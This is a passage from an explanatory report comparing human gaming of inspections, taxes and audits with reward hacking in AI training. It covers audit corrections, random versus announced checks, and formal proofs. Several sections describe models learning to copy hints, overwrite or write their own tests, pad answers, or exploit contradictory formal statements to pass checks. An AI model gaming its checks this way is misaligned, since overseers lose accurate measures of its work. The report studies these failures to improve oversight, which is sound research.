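Improvement can also last only as long as the check. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded strongly to a central inspection, but nearly all the responses disappeared as soon as it ended. This counts as relocation only if care at other times becomes worse than it would have been without the inspection. Otherwise the gain is real but brief. The inspection ratings probably overstated the homes' quality, but they still predicted which homes were better.

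### Why did some checks lose more than others?

| Added check | Gain where it applied | Change elsewhere | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Ecuadorian firms that amended their returns | $86,036 more revenue per return | $80,184 more costs per return | 93% |
| Small shipments to the Philippines | $21.9 million more duty | $33.3 million less duty on goods sent to export zones | 152%, though 100% is also plausible |
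| Guaranteed audits of Indonesian roads | 8.5 points less missing spending | More jobs for officials' relatives | At most about 20%, by the rough calculation above |
| Invitations to Indonesian villagers | Savings on labour worth 3.7% of spending | Extra missing materials worth 1.0% of spending | About 25%, but very uncertain |
| Published scores of US nursing homes | Better published scores | Worse unpublished scores | Unknown |

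For the Ecuadorian firms, reporting extra costs was an almost perfect replacement for hiding revenue. A dollar of extra costs cancels a dollar of extra revenue, and firms could amend a tax return without sending supporting documents. Giving a cousin a job on the road project is a much poorer replacement for stealing gravel, because the cousin gets the wages, the village may get some useful work, and the number of jobs is limited.

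How much each check covered also mattered. The Indonesian auditors looked at both the accounts and the road, so stealing materials and stealing wages both became riskier. The Ecuadorian notices covered only revenue, and the Philippine reform closed one of several ways to avoid duty. Because these cases are few and differ in many other ways, comparing them can suggest reasons for the pattern but not prove them.

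In AI training, a rubric that adds up points may allow the same kind of offsetting as the Ecuadorian tax return. If a stricter judge stops giving easy credit for one criterion, a model may be able to recover the points by padding its answer to satisfy another. When the reward depends only on matching the right answer, extra text can't make up for a wrong answer.

### Would a trained model respond as people do?

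Fear of exposure restrains people, but models may have no equivalent. In Indonesia, auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings, and Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. A language model has no office to lose, so these results could make relocation to unchecked areas look rarer than it would be in training.

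Lu found in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* that nonprofit nursing homes responded to the published scores as strongly as for-profit ones did. Both improved on the disclosed measures and declined on the less disclosed ones. Nonprofit homes should have professional norms that discourage this, but having such norms does not seem to have made them behave much differently.

Training also applies a check far more often and more reliably than a tax authority can. Each Ecuadorian firm received at most a few notices, and more than four in five firms did not amend their returns. A model cannot ignore its reward, because the training algorithm changes the model directly. Arunkumar and colleagues trained each copy of their model for 150 steps, comparing several attempts at each step. This repetition creates many chances for an attempt to exploit a flaw in the check, and training then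 makes that behaviour more common.

Other differences make a model less likely to shift its gaming to whatever goes unchecked. An accountant can read a notice and work out at once how much extra cost will cancel the extra revenue, but reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick only if the model happens to try it during training.

A firm also keeps the money it saves by inventing costs, whereas a model trained on answer matching gets no extra reward for a fake derivation. The tax and customs cases therefore probably overstate how much faking that kind of training would produce. They are more like training in which the reward depends on a rater's or judge model's impression of the whole report.

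## Can an evaluator see from its own checks that gaming has moved?

An evaluator generally can't see this from its own checks, because a check gives the same verdicts whether the outputs it accepts are good or bad in ways it doesn't examine. The evaluator needs another source of information, such as an audit of the unchecked quality. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this limit for models trained with RLVR, and show in small experiments that audits can also correct the training.

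### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues divide outputs into correct ones, wrong ones that the check accepts, and ones it rejects. Let p be the share of outputs the check accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct output, the share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q).

Training raises p, because p is the average reward. It does not push q down, because a correct output and an accepted error earn the same reward. Suppose a model writes 1,000 scripts for the energy agency before training on its tests and another 1,000 afterwards.

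| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that pass | 500 (p = 0.5) | 700 (p = 0.7) |
| Passing scripts that are wrong | 50 (q = 0.1) | 280 (q = 0.4) |
| Correct scripts | 450 | 420 |

The pass rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but correctness has fallen from 0.45 to 0.42. Two changes compete here. A higher pass rate adds correct scripts, while a worse mix of passing scripts removes them. For small changes, correctness falls when

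p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

For a larger change, the comparison uses the midpoints between the old and new values. The worse mix then removes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the higher pass rate adds 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which gives the loss of 0.03.

### When does the wrong share grow?

Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong grows if the step increases accepted errors by a larger percentage than correct outputs. Moya and colleagues trace the difference between these increases to two sources.

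*Hack bias* comes from errors the model already makes. Training makes similar outputs more likely, and more so when these errors make up a larger share of the accepted outputs. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* comes from what rejected, correct, and accepted but wrong outputs have in common. Suppose rejected gas reports tend to sound tentative, correct ones fairly confident, and accepted but wrong ones most confident of all. A change that favours correct reports over rejected ones will then favour the accepted but wrong ones even more. Leakage can also be negative, so that moving away from rejected reports also moves the model away from accepted errors.

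Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the parameters must change to raise the log-probability of correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected outputs fastest. The length of each shows how fast that is. The wrong share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is leakage and the second is hack bias, which is never negative.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on contextual bandits, simple tasks in which a program picks one response from a fixed list for each prompt. In their main version, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the wrong share grows at first only if it starts above 0.25.

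| Wrong share at the start | Leakage plus bias at the start | Correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

They then kept the wrong share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage of −3, correctness rose throughout, but with leakage of +1 it soon began to fall. Correctness can therefore rise in one model and fall in another even if both have the same pass rate and the same wrong share.

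The condition describes one moment in training, and the groups' directions change as the model changes. Errors also don't always spread in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studies the mistakes in a real set of programming tests and reports that the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 training steps.

### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose the agency keeps every prompt, script, test result and change to the model's parameters, along with anything it can calculate from them. Moya and colleagues call this the training record and prove three limits on what can be learned from it.

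An evaluator can't tell from the record whether accepted errors exist. Two cases can have the same tests even if every passing script is correct in one and some passing scripts crash when a meter reading is missing in the other. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices in both cases, the first script is identical. The tests return the same result, so training changes the model in the same way and the next script is identical too. Moya and colleagues repeat this argument to show that the two records match at every step. An alarm based on the record is therefore as likely to go off when there are no errors as when there are some.

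Even if the agency learns that errors exist, it can't tell from the record which scripts are wrong. Consider two cases that both contain errors and produce the same record, but have the labels swapped, so that each passing script is correct in one case and wrong in the other. Any method that judges a particular passing script from the record must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. If the method involves chance, its probabilities of error in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

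The swapped cases also show that no correction based on the record is guaranteed to make errors rarer without making correct scripts rarer. Such a correction changes the model identically in both cases, but the scripts that training should discourage in one case are the ones it should preserve in the other.

A common safeguard is to penalize a model for moving too far from its original version. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, between the new and original models' outputs. The share of all outputs that are accepted errors can't differ from the original share by more than √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. The penalty can therefore prevent a large rise in accepted errors, but it also prevents a large fall.

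### How far do these limits reach?

The proofs concern guarantees that hold no matter which accepted outputs are correct. They therefore allow for absurd cases, such as every well-built script being wrong and every broken one being right. A programmer could dismiss that case after reading a few scripts. The proofs show that the evaluator needs knowledge from outside the check, but not that this knowledge is hard to get.

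Moya and colleagues acknowledge this, and some methods in earlier sections worked because their designers had such knowledge. Helff and colleagues exposed the lists because they knew that a general rule about trains should still work after every train gets a new name. In the experiment on access-control policies, anyone could have counted the extra features in the model's explanations, but only someone who knew that few of the features matter could have recognized a rising count as a sign of padding.

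Known error rates are another kind of outside knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes using a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers, estimating how often the original check was wrong to reject them, and adjusting training to account for those errors. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested this adjustment when a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the check accepts. Error rates can also change as models improve. In one study Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge's success at recognizing wrong outputs fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing them became stronger.

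Moya and colleagues also assume that the check stays fixed. If the analyst adds a test halfway through training, the pass rate can drop even though the model hasn't changed.

Another assumption is that the check never rejects a correct output. The three limits hold without it, because dropping it only adds possible cases. But the guarantees about corrections become weaker, since correct outputs that the check rejects could become rarer without anyone noticing.

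### Does the argument cover unchecked qualities?

Moya and colleagues write about wrong answers, so extending their argument to unchecked dimensions is an interpretation. The proofs seem to allow it because they require only that the check does not distinguish correct from wrong outputs among those it accepts. Tests likewise do not distinguish maintainable from unmaintainable scripts among those that pass. We can therefore count a script as "correct" only if it passes the tests and a colleague could maintain it. The wrong share q then becomes the share of passing scripts that a colleague could not maintain.

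*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) similarly treats tests that ignore an agent's side effects as a form of verifier error. It cites a report that a record-deletion check in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated records. The interpretation does need a cut-off, because maintainability is a matter of degree.

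Suppose the analyst adds a check on citations, and the share of reports that pass it rises from 50 to 70 per cent during training. The analyst cannot tell from these results whether the derivations got better, got worse or stayed the same. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in practice when scores on their medical rubric rose while overall quality fell.

### What audits add

In Moya and colleagues' model, an audit reveals whether an accepted output is correct. Training can use the results to reduce errors like those the audits find. But correct and wrong outputs depend on the same parameters, so a crude correction could also make correct outputs rarer.

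Their *projected audit correction* tries to avoid this. Let g be the direction that raises acceptance fastest and h the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. Training adds the correction

−λ(h − (g · h / ‖g‖²)g),

where λ sets its strength. Subtracting the part of h that lies along g leaves a change with no immediate effect on acceptance. Since every accepted output is either correct or wrong, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs. Errors actually decline only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the ordinary reward's push towards them.

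The auditor can check a random sample of the accepted outputs. If she checks each one with a probability of 0.25, she counts each error she finds four times to account for errors in the outputs she didn't check. This gives the right correction on average, though it may be off for any single batch.

In a bandit experiment that began with correct, wrong and rejected responses equally likely, the projected correction reduced errors and raised correctness throughout. The version without the projection at first reduced both errors and correctness, and ordinary training increased errors. Errors fell as Moya and colleagues audited a larger share of responses. With a small neural network, errors stayed common when audits covered few of them but fell almost to zero when coverage was broad.

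The language-model experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but only the last pair was checked. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The model was first trained on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then given 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

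| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary reward | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audit correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With audit correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With audit correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

With the ordinary reward, acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent while the model was learning to copy the hint, so to an evaluator who saw only the check's results, the model would have looked nearly perfect. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs preserved nearly all the benefit of full auditing, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

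The projection mattered less than the audits. Full auditing without the projection still ended with 98.4 per cent correct. The projection mainly helped early on. After five rounds, on a separate set of prompts, correctness was 85.0 per cent with it and 65.6 per cent without it.

These results are averages over five runs on an artificial task, with one obvious shortcut and audits that were never wrong. Each correction was also at least as large as the ordinary training step, which may have made the shortcut unusually easy to suppress.

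Random audits can fail when the correction is too weak. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could pass by writing its own tests. They audited a random third of the passing programs and penalized those that were wrong. Accepted errors still made up 46 to 56 per cent of programs late in training, compared with 53 per cent without audits. When they instead audited random groups of programs and scaled up the results to account for the unaudited groups, errors fell below 4 per cent in all three runs. Which programs they audited also made a large difference.

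### An audit covers only what the auditor examines

In the digit task, a program could calculate the entire right answer, so the audit covered everything that mattered. But if a senior programmer audits the agency's scripts only for bugs, maintainability remains unchecked, and the argument about identical records applies again, with her findings added to the record. Li and colleagues warn that if a stronger check has blind spots, training with it would push a model towards them.

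An auditor can also define a fault too narrowly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes ten training runs in which the researchers removed every output they defined as reward hacking. Their definition covered only outputs in which the model overwrote the test and did not also write a correct solution. Reward hacking still emerged in four of the runs. Although the labels were accurate, training continued to reward correct solutions that also overwrote the test, so the model kept overwriting it.

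The analyst therefore has to audit derivations to learn whether a citation check has moved gaming into them. She could read a random sample of accepted reports from before the check and another from after training with it. Suppose 5 of 50 derivations are invalid in the first sample and 20 of 50 in the second. The difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 10 to 15 per cent would be much harder to detect, because she would need about 350 reports from each period for the difference to reach two standard errors. She would also need a similar comparison without the citation check to rule out that the derivations would have got worse anyway.

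## Which ways of checking leave less room for gaming to move?

Formal proof leaves the least room for gaming, but only for requirements that someone can state exactly. For other qualities, the better designs either give every quality some weight or start from a system that already tends to supply what nobody checks. Keeping checks secret helps less when training AI than it does with people, and weakening a reward usually loses some of the quality it encouraged.

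### Should the system know what the analyst will check?

Suppose the analyst cares about four qualities of the gas report but has time to check only one. She could announce her choice in advance, or pick at random once the report arrives. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this choice with policing a road. If the police announce which stretch they are watching, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police hide, drivers may slow down everywhere, but they won't slow down at all if the chance of a fine is too small.

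Suppose the system receives a penalty of 10 for failing a check, and supplies a quality only if the effort is less than the penalty it expects for neglecting that quality. If the analyst announces which of four qualities will be checked, the expected penalty is 10 for that quality and 0 for the others. If the analyst checks one of the four at random, the expected penalty is 2.5 for each. The analyst could also announce a shortlist and pick from it at random. The table gives the number of qualities the system supplies under each plan, using invented figures.

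| Effort to supply each quality | One announced | Shortlist of two | Shortlist of three | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spreading the check over all four qualities works best when honest work is easy and fails completely when honest work is a little harder. Lazear likewise concludes that incentives should be concentrated when people find the desired action hard, so teachers should announce the exact content of a test to students who find learning hard.

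The shortlists do best in the middle rows. Police sometimes make a similar compromise. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police trying to minimize crime may do best with occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance instead of a constant level.

If honest work takes less effort as models improve, an evaluator can spread the same number of checks over more qualities. But the table assumes that a neglected quality always fails its check. If a model can fake a derivation well enough to pass, the possibility that the analyst will check it does not discourage faking.

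### Why might a secret formula produce more balanced work?

Even an evaluator who can measure everything may have a reason to hide how much each measurement counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who knows which one he finds easier, while his employer doesn't. The employer wants both done, but the worker values an extra pound equally whichever task earns it, so if she pays the same rate for both, he does only the easier one.

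She could fix this by paying more for the task a worker finds harder, if she knew which it was. Letting each worker choose between a contract that pays more for code and one that pays more for prose doesn't solve the problem, because a worker who finds code easy will choose the one that pays more for code and write nothing but code. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such contracts gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

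Their alternative is to toss a coin after the work is done. Let x₁ and x₂ be measured performance on the two tasks. The worker receives a fixed sum plus either

β(x₁ + kx₂) or β(x₂ + kx₁),

each with probability one half. Here β sets the strength of the reward and k, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the less favoured task counts. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of each task so that he earns a reasonable amount whichever way the coin lands. The lower k is, the more he has to lose from specializing.

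A worker who dislikes risk must be paid more to accept the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues find that an open formula is better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need the tasks to be balanced. The secret formula is better if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements contain little noise.

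In most of the real cases they cite, people gamed a known formula. The magazine *U.S. News* publishes the weights it uses to rank American law schools, and some schools have responded by cutting full-time places to raise their students' median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. These cases don't establish that hiding the weights would have prevented the gaming, though they do make secrecy look attractive.

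### Does the uncertainty survive training?

Reinforcement learning ordinarily raises a model's average reward without accounting for risk. Under the coin toss, the average reward is β(1 + k)/2 for each unit of either task. This is the same reward as under an open formula with equal weights, which leads to specialization.

For example, suppose a model has 1 unit of effort, and each unit of script quality takes 1 unit of effort while each unit of derivation quality takes 1.25. If training rewards one quality at random, putting all the effort into the script earns an average of 0.50, while making both equally good earns 0.44, so the model will learn to neglect the derivation.

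Developers could build risk aversion into the reward. If the reward is the square root of whichever quality the coin selects, the best plan is a script of quality 0.56 and a derivation of quality 0.36. This earns 0.67 on average, whereas a script alone still earns 0.50. Most of the incentive to work on both comes from the square root, so developers who can measure both qualities every time could apply it to each and skip the coin.

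Lazear's argument applies better to training, because it never depended on a dislike of risk. In the table, if one of the four qualities is checked at random, each is worth supplying when a quarter of the penalty exceeds the effort. A model trained for thousands of steps would learn roughly that average penalty. Random selection therefore applies many checks at partial strength without running them all each time, provided the model can't predict from the prompt which check will follow.

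Repeated sampling effectively reveals the whole list of checks, because every check that affects the reward shapes the model. If the analyst samples from four qualities but cares about a fifth, nothing protects the fifth from gaming. Developers can keep a check secret by leaving it out of training, but it then works as an audit, not as a reward.

The random draw also adds noise. When an algorithm compares eight attempts at the same calculation, a poor attempt can outscore a good one because it drew an easier check. Drawing one check and applying it to all eight avoids this.

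The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues mixed correct and faulty arithmetic checks. How often the correct check was needed to discourage the shortcut varied between runs, apparently because it has to outweigh the reward the shortcut gets from the faulty check, as in Lazear's argument.

### What does a weaker reward cost?

The analyst could make the existing check matter less instead of checking more. Holmström and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. An employer can encourage an activity either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it, but if she can't measure the activity, she can only do the second.

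Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI. In their self-driving example, the designer might weaken the reward for speed so that an unreliable reward for cooperative driving has more influence. They add that leaving out an easily measured outcome altogether may sometimes be best. The earlier example of tests and maintainability shows that the loss can be large. The table uses the case in which the two are substitutes (γ = 0.5) and varies only the reward for passing tests.

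| Reward for passing tests | Effort on tests | Effort on maintainability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

Halving the reward brings back effort on maintainability but cuts effort on tests by two thirds. If the script's value is the sum of the two efforts, every cut in the reward lowers that value. A cut would raise it only if a unit of effort on maintainability were worth more than twice as much as a unit on tests. If the value is instead the product of the two efforts, because a script that lacks either quality is useless, the best reward is 1.25.

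Cutting the reward is a mistake when the checked and unchecked qualities are complements. With γ = −0.5, halving the reward lowers effort on both. Rewarding right answers in mathematics seems to have made reasoning sounder, so a weaker reward might well have produced worse reasoning.

Halving the reward for passing tests also changes nothing under Group Relative Policy Optimization if it is the only reward, because the method divides each group's rewards by their spread. Developers would instead have to mix in other rewards, penalize the model more for moving away from its original version, or stop training sooner. Stopping sooner might sacrifice little in some cases. In Helff and colleagues' experiment with train puzzles, the model's ability to find real rules had levelled off by about the time it started to pass with lists.

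Holmström and Milgrom cite suggestive evidence from research on electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when some of the work was hard to measure. Their theory explains this by the weaker incentives employees usually face.

They also propose dividing the work so that one person gets the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. The energy agency could use one model to calculate the saving, trained strictly on right answers, and a different model to explain the policy background. The strong reward for the calculation would then not draw effort away from the explanation. But dividing the work can't separate two qualities of the same text, such as a script's correctness and its maintainability, which depend on the same lines of code.

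### Can one score cover every quality?

Wang and Huang argue that replacing the separate checks with a single mark for the whole report would make things worse. They say a single score gives the agent "exactly one dimension of feedback", so the agent can improve in only one direction and the rest are uncontrolled. If a report had a hundred qualities that mattered, the score would control only one hundredth of them.

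This doesn't follow, and their own model shows why. They define the best allocation of effort as the one that maximizes

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_N q_N,

where each q is a quality and each w is its true value to the person. That sum is a single number. If the evaluator could use it as the score, an agent that maximized the score would choose the best allocation. Even the separate checks in their model affect the agent only through a weighted sum, so counting the numbers that an evaluator reports is a poor way to count the qualities that it covers.

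The directions they call uncontrolled are harmless. In the earlier calculation, the four equally valuable qualities are each at their best level of 0.5. If the score is their sum, raising the citations to 0.6 while lowering the derivation to 0.4 changes neither the score nor the report's value. The fixed budget also rules out this change, because each quality is the square root of the effort it receives, so the two would need 0.52 units of effort instead of 0.50.

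Because a single score loses information, an analyst can't tell from a mark of 1.7 which part of the report is weak, and a model may need more attempts to discover what raised its mark. But the best report still gets the highest mark.

The main limit on checking is what the judge can perceive. Suppose the score responds fully to the other three qualities but less than fully to the validity of the derivation, and the agent follows only the score.

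| Response of the score to the derivation | Effort on the derivation | True total quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 25% | 2.00 |
| Half | 7.7% | 1.94 |
| None | 0% | 1.73 |

Even when a judge notices half of any change in the derivation, the agent drops most of its effort on the derivation. If the judge also responds to how the derivation looks, the agent may put effort into that as well.

The experiments gave conflicting results because judges differ in which faults they can detect. When Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of models give an overall verdict without a rubric, the panel detected faults that the rubric had rewarded. The students in the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues also gave one overall verdict, but training the model made them easier to mislead.

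Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a broader score, based on consequences instead of a judge's opinion. Economists have long known that an employer can sometimes solve an incentive problem by selling the business to the worker, who then bears all the results of his decisions. Similarly, a company that trains a system to label photographs could reward it partly for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. An offensive label would lower the score on all three measures, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

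For the energy agency, such a score might be the time a colleague needs to update the script a year later. This would measure maintainability without anyone having to define it. But the result arrives late, depends partly on the colleague, and can't be collected for thousands of training attempts.

### What if the system already tends to supply what nobody checks?

An employer who can't measure careful work can still try to hire someone careful. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *Misaligned Agents* that she should often hire someone who values the badly measured part of the job even more than she does.

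In one model, a manager divides a company's resources between two aims, such as profit and environmental performance. She knows more than the board about what each use of the resources will achieve. The board wants her to act on that knowledge, so it ties her pay to measured results, mostly to profit because it is easier to measure. This leads her to put too much into profit. Raising the pay for environmental results wouldn't help much, since she could score better on the poor environmental measures without improving the environment.

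A manager with the opposite bias offsets the pull. In the simplest version, where every source of uncertainty is equally large, the board's ideal manager would, if left alone, give profit a share of

a* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k).

Here a* is the share the board prefers. The correlations between measured and actual results are ρ₁ for profit and ρ₂ for the environment. A higher c means the manager loses more by departing from her own preferred split, and a higher k means the company loses more by departing from the board's. The table applies the paper's formulas with a* = 0.5, ρ₁ = 0.9, ρ₂ = 0.1 and c = k = 1.

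| | Manager who agrees with the board | Board's ideal manager |
|---|---|---|
| Share for profit if left alone | 50% | 30% |
| Strength of pay for profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Strength of pay for environmental results | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share for profit under that pay | 63% | 50% |

On average, the biased manager does exactly what the board wants, even though her pay favours profit more strongly. Unlike a weaker reward, her bias protects the badly measured aim without making her less responsive to the well-measured one.

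Chaigneau and Sahuguet also find that the board should hire a manager who agrees with it when she knows nothing useful that the board doesn't, when the measurements are perfect or worthless, or when one measurement reveals exactly how she divided the resources.

The paper presents a theory with some suggestive examples. Companies that advertise environmental commitments often tie very little of their executives' pay to them, which one critic called "window dressing". Chaigneau and Sahuguet offer a more charitable explanation, that these companies hire executives who already care about the environment. Tying so little pay to environmental results is consistent with both explanations, so a test would have to look at whom the companies hire.

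For a language model, the manager's bias corresponds to what the model does when nothing rewards it, which depends on its earlier training. Developers could first train it on reports with unusually careful derivations, then reward right answers. The penalty for moving away from the original model would correspond to c, because it discourages the model from changing its original habits. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did something close to this. They trained their model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning before rewarding right answers, and its answers then came to depend on the reasoning.

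Wang and Huang's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. The table shows the total quality of the four-quality report, calculated from their equations, for two sizes of the alignment gap, which is smaller when evaluation drives less of the agent's behaviour.

| Qualities checked | Alignment gap of 0.8 | Alignment gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.96 |

With one quality checked, halving the gap helps more than adding two checks. Wang and Huang describe better coverage and a smaller gap as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In this example they are substitutes, because adding two checks raises the total by 0.32 when the gap is large and by only 0.02 when it is small. The inequality Wang and Huang state also implies that they are substitutes, so the label "complements" seems to be a mistake. Developers who can't check much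 therefore have the most to gain from improving a model's habits.

It can be hard to find out whether a model has these habits. A company can look at a manager's career, but a developer who wants to know whether a model writes valid derivations unprompted has to read some derivations. The manager's preferences also stay fixed in the theory, whereas training changes the model itself, and enough reward for right answers could remove the habit that was supposed to balance that reward. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model would slow this loss, but it would slow improvement too.

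### What does a formal proof leave unchecked?

A *proof assistant* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program catches gaps that a tired reader would miss. This removes most of the faults found in models' mathematical reasoning, including unjustified leaps to a result and unstated assumptions. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification could in principle cover every quality that matters, in which case their argument that some qualities will inevitably be neglected wouldn't apply.

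OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without this kind of check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reports ten new results by an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a widely used proof assistant. A reader who trusts Lean can know that the formal theorem is true without following the argument line by line.

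She still has to make sure that the formal theorem is the one OpenAI claims to have proved, because Lean cannot check the theorem against what its author meant. In 2022, a reader noticed a typing error in a problem that OpenAI had released with a machine-checked proof. The problem involved two functions, f and g, but the line that should have defined g defined f a second time. The proof was valid for the problem as written, but Polu (2022), replying for OpenAI on a forum for Lean users, agreed that the error made the problem much easier than the original. He added that the student contractors who translated the problems had made similar errors before.

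Such an error can make a theorem trivial. Suppose one line states that f(x) = 2x + 1 for every x and another that f(x) = x + 2. Setting x to 0 gives 1 = 2, a contradiction from which any conclusion follows. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs would encourage it to use the contradiction, which takes much less work than solving the problem.

Proofs about programs have the same weakness. The agency could require a proof that its script never outputs a negative meter reading. A script that outputs nothing meets this requirement, and a proof assistant would rightly accept the proof. As with tests, whether this is a coverage gap or a verifier error depends on what the agency meant the proof to establish.

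The remaining room for gaming depends on who writes the formal statement. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that is easy to prove. If a person writes the statement first, the model can exploit only that person's mistakes. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, so an expert can check more in the same time. She can also ask users of the proof assistant, or another model, to try to derive an absurdity such as 1 = 2 from the assumptions. Success would expose a contradiction, though failure wouldn't prove that the statement matches what she meant.

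Lean does not check credit or novelty, so a proof can be correct in every step and still give a false impression of who had the idea. After mathematicians studied OpenAI's ten results, Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

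Much of the gas report can't be formally checked, for the same reason. A proof assistant could confirm that the 11 per cent figure follows from the meter readings and a list of assumptions. One of those assumptions would be that the households without the subsidy were otherwise like the ones with it, which no proof can establish. Formal checking would at least make the assumption explicit, so the analyst would know where to look.
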